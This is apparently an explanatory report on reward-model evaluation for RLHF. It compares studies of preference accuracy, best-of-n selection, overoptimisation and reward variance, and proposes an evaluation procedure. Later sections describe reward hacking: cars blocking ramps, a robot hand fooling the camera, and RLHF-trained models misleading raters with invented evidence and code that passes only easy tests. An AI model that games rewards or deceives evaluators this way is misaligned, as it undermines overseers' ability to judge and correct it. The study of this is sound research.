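| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on human preferences | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
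| Nine from the Tulu line, with matching training prompts | 50–69 | 60–64% | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three trained to be bad, on swapped labels | 6–41 | 36–62% | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 70–73 | 63–64% | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu line, with other training prompts | 66–67 | 61% | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, yet the chatbots trained with them all finished within 1.2 points of each other. The reward model with the best PPO result, 60.7, had the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine. Malik and colleagues conclude that PPO results level off once a reward model is reasonably good. Their method may have narrowed the spread, because for each reward model they reported the best intermediate version of the chatbot over several settings, which hides any damage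 from later training.

Restriction of range strongly affects the correlation in these data. Accuracy on human preferences has a correlation of only 0.12 with the PPO result among the nine good reward models, but 0.96 when the three bad ones are included. Accuracy identifies a reward model that is wrong most of the time, but it barely helps in choosing among the nine decent ones. It can also miss a bad model. One of the three agreed with people on 62.2% of pairs, as often as most of the good ones, but the chatbot trained with it scored only 56.4. The reward model's score of 41 on RewardBench 2 was a clearer warning.

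Across the same nine reward models, accuracy on human preferences predicted best-of-16 results well (correlation 0.90). But best-of-16 results did not predict the PPO results (correlation −0.11), and neither did accuracy.

The three reward models in the third row come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the chatbot in training comes from the Tulu line. Llama Instruct and Tulu start from the same base model and split only in later training. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and the best results in selection, but PPO with them improved the chatbot by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 points for the nine in the first row.

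One comparison comes close to isolating the cause. Two reward models were trained on the same preference data with the same settings, but one started from Tulu and the other from Llama. Each agreed with people on 63.5% of pairs. The Llama-based model scored higher in selection (54.7 against 53.6) but lower in PPO (56.4 against 59.5). The gap between the groups remained when the researchers reran the Llama-based and other mismatched reward models with a weaker penalty. However, this evidence covers only three reward models and one chatbot, and the experiment does not show why a shared model line should matter so much.

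### Similar preference scores, different training results

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a divergence between two sizes of one reward model, POLAR, which scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. POLAR first learns to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model, then learns from human rankings.

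The preference test gave POLAR the top-ranked answer to each question as a reference and checked whether it scored the second-ranked answer above the third. Most questions came from the RMB benchmark, where LLM judges ranked the answers, according to Malik and colleagues. Dou and colleagues added questions from real users, with answers ranked manually. The versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters did about equally well. On science and technology questions, for example, they beat the best competitor by 24.9 and 26.2 points. The researchers then used both versions to train four chatbots with PPO and averaged the results over 20 standard tests.

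| Chatbot | Before training | With POLAR-1.8B | With POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

Dou and colleagues describe a significant advantage for the larger version and see it as a limitation of preference tests. Calling the advantage significant is fair for Llama, where the gap is 3.6 points. For InternLM3 and Qwen2.5-7B, the gap is about half a point, which a second training run could easily reverse.

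They make their case better with a further experiment, in which they trained versions of POLAR without the first stage. These versions remained competitive in the preference test, but InternLM3 scored only 59.5 when trained with the small one and 60.8 with the large one, compared with 62.6 and 63.2 for the full POLAR models. A developer who looked only at the preference test might have dropped the first stage as unnecessary.

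### Where the studies agree and where they conflict

Each study found reward models with similar agreement that led to clearly different trained systems. The two studies that measured both outcomes also found that accuracy predicts the results of selection better than the results of reinforcement learning. Only Frick and colleagues provide evidence that accuracy is a better predictor than system-level rank correlation, although the effect of averaging over whole systems is an independent reason to expect this.

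Estimates of how well accuracy predicts training results vary widely across the studies, from 0.71 with DPO and 0.61 with PPO in the synthetic test to close to zero for the nine matched reward models. Much of this variation could come from the choice of reward models, since the synthetic test deliberately included some trained on many wrong labels, which widened the range of quality. A single estimate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the reward models varied in quality.

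The conflict over lineage is harder to explain. In the Arena experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward produced the third-best Llama chatbot even though it comes from a different family, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which, judging by its name, shares a base with the chatbot, produced no improvement. The larger version of POLAR, which started from an InternLM model, raised Llama's average by 9 points in PPO. So shared lineage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. The mismatch Malik and colleagues found may depend on details of their set-up, so developers should test for it instead of ruling out reward models from other families.

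Studies can differ on which reward model is best for training the same chatbot. Frick et al. and Dou et al. both trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with what appear to be the same four reward models.

| Reward model | Arena score after DPO | Average on 20 tests after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 48.1 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 47.7 |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 | 49.2 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 | 49.4 |

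InternLM2-7B clearly won the users' vote, while both Skywork models did better on the standard tests. The training algorithm and the prompts also differed, so the table can't show which difference mattered. But users' votes and tests of knowledge or mathematics measure different things, and no single agreement statistic can predict both when a different reward model does best on each.

The chatbots trained in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Larger systems may be better at finding answers that a reward model overrates, or may need less help from it.

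### A version that a team can afford

A team that wants to choose a reward model for its own system can use best-of-n selection to cover many candidates and save training for a few:

1. **Fix the outcome and the main statistic.** If users' preferences matter, people should judge the results. Choosing one agreement statistic in advance avoids picking the best of 49 afterwards.
2. **Assemble about a dozen scorers.** Different versions of the team's own reward model count. One should be a rule that prefers the longer answer, and one should have learned from partly swapped labels. If the test can't tell these two from the serious candidates, it can't tell the candidates apart either.
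3. **Generate 16 answers to each of 600 prompts** with the system that the team will train. Half the prompts serve to measure agreement with people, with some pairs in which both answers are good. The other half serve for selection.
4. **Judge the picks.** For each prompt, people compare every answer that some scorer picked with one random answer, without knowing which is which. Scorers will often pick the same answer. If they pick five different ones on average, this takes 1,500 comparisons, and each scorer's win rate has a margin of about 6 points.
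5. **Train with three reward models, twice each.** Good choices are the leader, one with similar agreement from another family, and one that is clearly weaker. The training algorithm should be the one the team plans to use, on a smaller system from the same line if necessary.
6. **Compare the trained systems** at a training step fixed in advance, or after they have drifted equally far from the original.

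The number of votes needed in the last step depends on the size of the difference the team wants to detect. If people prefer one system 60% of the time, about 200 votes are enough to detect the difference in four tests out of five. If they prefer it 56% of the time, the largest gap in the Arena experiment, about 540 votes are needed. The second training run is worth doing because it shows how much two runs with the same reward model differ. If they differ as much as runs with different reward models, the team has no basis for ranking the reward models.

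With only three reward models, ranking them by agreement will give the same order as ranking them by training outcome one time in six by chance. The test can therefore help a team choose among its candidates, but it can't establish that agreement predicts training outcomes in general. Distinguishing a true correlation of 0.7 from zero takes about 14 reward models, and raising the lower end of the confidence interval to 0.5 takes about 40. Few teams could afford that many training runs at once, but a team that trains systems regularly can build up the sample over time by recording the agreement and outcome for every reward model it uses.

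## Why a reward model can agree with people and still train badly

A reward model that agrees well with people can still train a system badly for three reasons. Training may produce answers unlike any that people rated. The reward model may rank answers correctly but give them such similar scores that the system learns slowly. Or the reward model may agree with the raters because it has learned their mistakes.

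### Answers that the sample lacked

Suppose that for 999 in 1,000 of a chatbot's answers, a reward model's scores and the answers' true quality both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.70. The remaining 1 in 1,000 have a feature, such as an invented citation, that puts their scores 5 standard deviations above average, although their quality is 3 standard deviations below. Including these answers lowers the correlation only to 0.67, and a random sample of 200 answers has an 82% chance of containing none of them.

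The flaw matters once developers use the scores to choose the best of several answers. The table gives averages for the chosen answer, in standard deviations from the average answer.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one is flawed | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 6% | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 23% | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −1.1 |

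If the candidates include a flawed answer, the reward model almost always scores it highest. Up to about 60 candidates, the benefit of having more answers to choose from outweighs this risk, but beyond that quality falls. The score keeps rising even then, so a developer who watches only the score will miss the decline.

Reinforcement learning can do the same. If training fully optimises the reward minus the usual penalty for drift, the share of flawed answers in the chatbot's output rises from 0.1% to 8% when the penalty's strength $\beta$ is 1, and to 75% when it is 0.5.

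### How much a correlation can guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They start from a base policy, which for a chatbot is the system before training. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In the example, choosing from 1,000 answers is reward hacking by this definition, but choosing from 256 is not, even though it gives worse answers than choosing from 64. Researchers use the term "overoptimisation" for any stretch in which further optimisation raises the score but lowers quality.

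In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. Higher average speed goes with shorter journeys when the self-driving cars drive much as people do. But when researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone on the ramps stood still. The trained cars did about 25 times worse than the base policy on the true measure. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so a sample of ordinary driving would not have revealed the problem.

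Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much true improvement a correlation of $r$ guarantees:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The $\Delta$ terms are the gains over the base policy, and the $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It grows quickly when the new policy favours behaviour that was rare under the base policy. The square root allows for the worst case, in which the proxy's errors all lie where the policy has moved.

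For best-of-$n$ selection, $\chi^2$ is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. In the example, choosing from 4 answers guarantees a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations (the actual gain is 0.7). Choosing from 16 guarantees no gain, because the lower bound is −0.3, although the actual gain is 1.2. A correlation of 0.67 by itself therefore guarantees a gain only when selection is very mild. Whether stronger selection helps depends on where the reward model's errors lie, which the correlation does not measure.

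The bound is a reason to penalise $\chi^2$ divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of drift. Laidlaw and colleagues tried both on a chatbot, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The chatbot's true reward was 16.37 before training and 9.16 after training without a penalty. After training with a penalty, it was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for $\chi^2$. Both penalties prevented the drop, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. These results use the best strength found for each penalty, which a developer who cannot measure the true reward would have to guess.

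Systems that act over many steps need a different measure of drift. In a simulator of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. In that simulator, penalising changes in the situations the policy reached worked better than penalising changes in its actions. The distinction matters more as developers train chatbots on long conversations and tasks with tools.

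### Curves of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall of true reward systematically. They avoided the cost of human labels by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled the comparisons on which they trained smaller reward models, and they then optimised against the smaller ones. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the new system and the original. The true reward followed

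$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The term with $a$ describes the early gain, and the term with $b$ the growing loss. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ 0.25, best-of-$n$ selection would peak at a $d$ of 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. The researchers settled on the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

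Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It did not raise the true reward at a given distance from the original system, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. If the score equals quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score always means higher expected quality. With a correlation of 0.70, each extra point of score adds 0.49 points of quality on average, however high the score. Selecting harder therefore still raises expected quality, though by less than it raises the score. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, so their reward models must have made errors of another kind, such as overrating particular answers.

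Pairwise accuracy doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error either. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* plots the true score against the strength of selection for reward models of similar accuracy. When one reward model supplied the true score, selecting harder by the other models' scores caused almost no decline, but when a different one supplied it, the true score fell for nearly all of them.

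Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods such as DPO, which train a system on preferences directly. The formula that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well when GPT-4's preferences were used in place of the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

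The newest work asks how far developers can optimise with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward, $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original system cannot raise the limit on the gain. The logarithm also means that extra data helps only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 makes $\sqrt{\log M}$ only 1.4 times as large.

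The researchers tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and smaller reward models as proxies, choosing from up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward at each amount of data followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. For that proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square-root formula in particular. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better.

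Developers can draw only limited conclusions from the result. The proof assumes that comparisons provide no information about answers that were not compared, whereas real reward models generalise to new answers. The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so part of the improvement may come from a greater variety of prompts. They also did not test the formula on human preferences or by training a policy.

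### Labelling the answers that training favours

The usual remedy is to collect fresh labels on the trained system's outputs. In the example, when the reward model chooses from 1,000 answers, 63% of its choices are flawed. Five labels on those choices would miss the flaw less than 1% of the time, whereas 200 labels on random answers would miss it 82% of the time. When the reward model chooses from only 64 answers, 50 labels on its choices would include a flawed one 96% of the time.

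Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the timing of new labels matters. Frequent labeling rounds waste information from existing labels, while long gaps let the system move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. Between rounds, developers can watch the KL divergence or the disagreement among several reward models. Neither measures quality, but a sharp rise in either is a reason to collect labels sooner.

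Fresh labels are better at correcting scores that are too high than scores that are too low. Casper and colleagues explain that features with overestimated rewards become more common in the system's output, where raters can catch them. Features with underestimated rewards disappear, so raters no longer see the answers that could correct the mistake. Keeping some answers from earlier versions of the system in each round would reduce this risk.

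### Correct rankings with scores too close together

Training depends on the distances between scores, which pairwise accuracy does not measure. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to write three answers, A, B and C, in rising order of quality. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, so its pairwise accuracy is perfect. Another scores them 0.20, 0.10 and 0.90, which reverses A and B.

A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts a system in proportion to how far each answer's reward lies from the average. In the simplest case, where each answer $y$ has its own adjustable parameter, the adjustment is

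$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's probability and $\bar r$ the average reward. For answer C this gives 0.003 with the accurate reward model and 0.167 with the other, so the less accurate one promotes the best answer 50 times as strongly. Its mistake about A and B does little harm, since training makes both less likely.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a general result. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the answers that the current system writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between two such answers' scores:

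$$V=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

Their theorem states that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

with $V$ averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score. The reason is that when the scores of likely answers are close together, the gradient is small, and Razin and colleagues show that it cannot grow quickly during training either.

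Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets almost every pair wrong can be fast if it scores one good answer far above all the others. The researchers prove this only for systems with a separate parameter for each answer, which real language models do not have. They stress that accuracy is still desirable, because inaccurate reward models are usually more prone to reward hacking.

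Best-of-$n$ selection is an exception because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

### Whether normalising the rewards helps

Developers can multiply a reward model's scores by a constant, so Razin and colleagues put all the rewards on the same scale before training. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as a stand-in for true human preference, and trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs of the chatbot's own answers and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

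| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers for 100% of prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They then used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The perfectly accurate reward model raised true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised true reward more than training on ArmoRM's original scores, whose variance was 0.256. With longer training, true reward stopped rising sooner under the imperfect reward models and could start to fall.

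After one pass, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own answers. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only six reward models, and the 95% interval for the first runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. The contrast also depends on the artificial sixth model. Among the other five, variance and this accuracy have a correlation above 0.99, so those five cannot show which of the two matters. The experiment shows that low variance can slow training, but not how often this happens with reward models that developers would use.

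The accuracy figures also show that high accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee high accuracy on the answers a reward model scores in training. Of the five reward models, the one with no training data from the chatbot was the most accurate on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the answers it had to score in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind were poor at training the chatbot and tended to cause reward hacking.

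Normalisation therefore did not remove the effect in these experiments, but a different kind might have. After the researchers' adjustment, the variance on the chatbot's own answers still ranged from 0.111 to 0.630, so the adjustment cannot have equalised the spread within each prompt. GRPO in its original form equalises it by dividing the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would cancel any compression that shrinks all the differences on a prompt equally.

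Dividing by the standard deviation would not correct uneven spacing between scores. If a reward model gives one terrible answer 0 and ten others between 0.90 and 0.91, the terrible answer determines most of the standard deviation, and the differences among the other ten stay tiny after the division. Dividing by a small standard deviation can also do harm. If a chatbot's answers to a prompt are all equally good and their scores differ only because of noise, the division makes the training signal from that noise as strong as one from real differences in quality.

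Reward variance depends on the chatbot being trained as well as on the reward model. In a further experiment with several chatbots and four public reward models, the reward model that produced the best result varied by chatbot. This might help explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results with reward models from a different line, although they did not measure variance.

A reward model with high variance can also train badly if it ranks answers inaccurately. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every chatbot, and its own score rose the most in training, but true reward did not rise to match because its rankings were inaccurate. Developers should report both accuracy and variance on on-policy answers. The variance needs no human labels, and they should compute it after applying the normalisation that training will use.

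### Mistakes that raters and reward model share

Fresh labels and a better spread of scores don't help if the labels are biased in a consistent way. Casper and colleagues observe that developers use human approval both to train a reward model and to evaluate it, so failures in training and evaluation will tend to coincide. The same applies to tests in which people judge the trained system, such as the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier. If raters favour confident answers, the reward model will learn to score them higher, training will make the system's answers more confident, and raters will approve of the result.

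A reward model can score well by favouring confident answers if the original system's confident answers are correct more often than its hesitant ones. Training the system with that reward model then makes its wrong answers sound confident too, so confidence no longer indicates which answers are correct.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. In one of these studies, training with a reward model based on Stack Exchange votes made answers longer and worse.

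Wen and colleagues tested whether training misleads real people, using tasks with known correct answers. In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning, then had people judge outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. People earned more when they were right, and had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

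The researchers based the programming reward on how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

| Compared with a person's judgement of a program | Correlation |
|---|---|
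| Another person's judgement | 0.63 |
| The reward (two easiest tests) | 0.59 |
| Actual correctness (all tests) | 0.49 |

By the usual check, this reward, which runs two easy tests, looks nearly as good as a human rater. It also agrees with human ratings more than a perfect measure of correctness does. An agreement threshold of 0.50 would accept this reward and reject the perfect measure.

Training on this reward raised evaluators' approval of the programs by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. The share of incorrect programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained models wrote partly incorrect programs that passed the tests evaluators tended to write. Their code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that evaluators look for.

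Correctness did not improve in programming, which is unsurprising because the reward ignored all but two tests. The results for question answering are harder to dismiss because those reward models were trained on human judgements. One learned from people's evaluations of answers and arguments for the same kind of question, and the other from general Chatbot Arena preferences. Approval rose by 6.0 points with the first and 9.4 with the second, but correctness again hardly improved. With the first reward model, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. After training, the model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue.

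Suppose half of a system's answers are correct, people accept 80% of the correct ones, and training raises their acceptance of wrong ones from 41% to 65%. Overall approval then rises from 60.5% to 72.5%, but the share of approved answers that are wrong also rises, from 34% to 45%.

The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters and set short time limits for raters, so its figures may not apply to newer systems or to raters who have more time. But it shows that ordinary training can produce misleading outputs without instructions or data designed to produce them.

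### Verifiable answers and better raters

When someone can verify a task's answers, developers can measure approval and correctness separately, before and after training. If approval rises much more than correctness, the raters are probably being misled. With about 100 wrong answers from each version of the system, developers would have a better than 90% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptance as large as the one from 41% to 65%.

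The verification has to be thorough, even when it is automatic and objective. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the system learned to pass the two easy tests without solving the problem. Developers should keep some tests out of the reward and use them only for checking. Success on mathematics or code is also weak evidence about advice or essays, where raters may miss different kinds of errors.

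For tasks without verifiable answers, developers can give raters more time or use experts. In the question-answering dataset, groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers to the questions on which the three-minute raters often failed. But Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries even with unlimited time.

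Sometimes raters lack information rather than time or skill. Casper and colleagues describe researchers who trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched flat images. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. A second camera would have helped those raters more than extra time with the same images.
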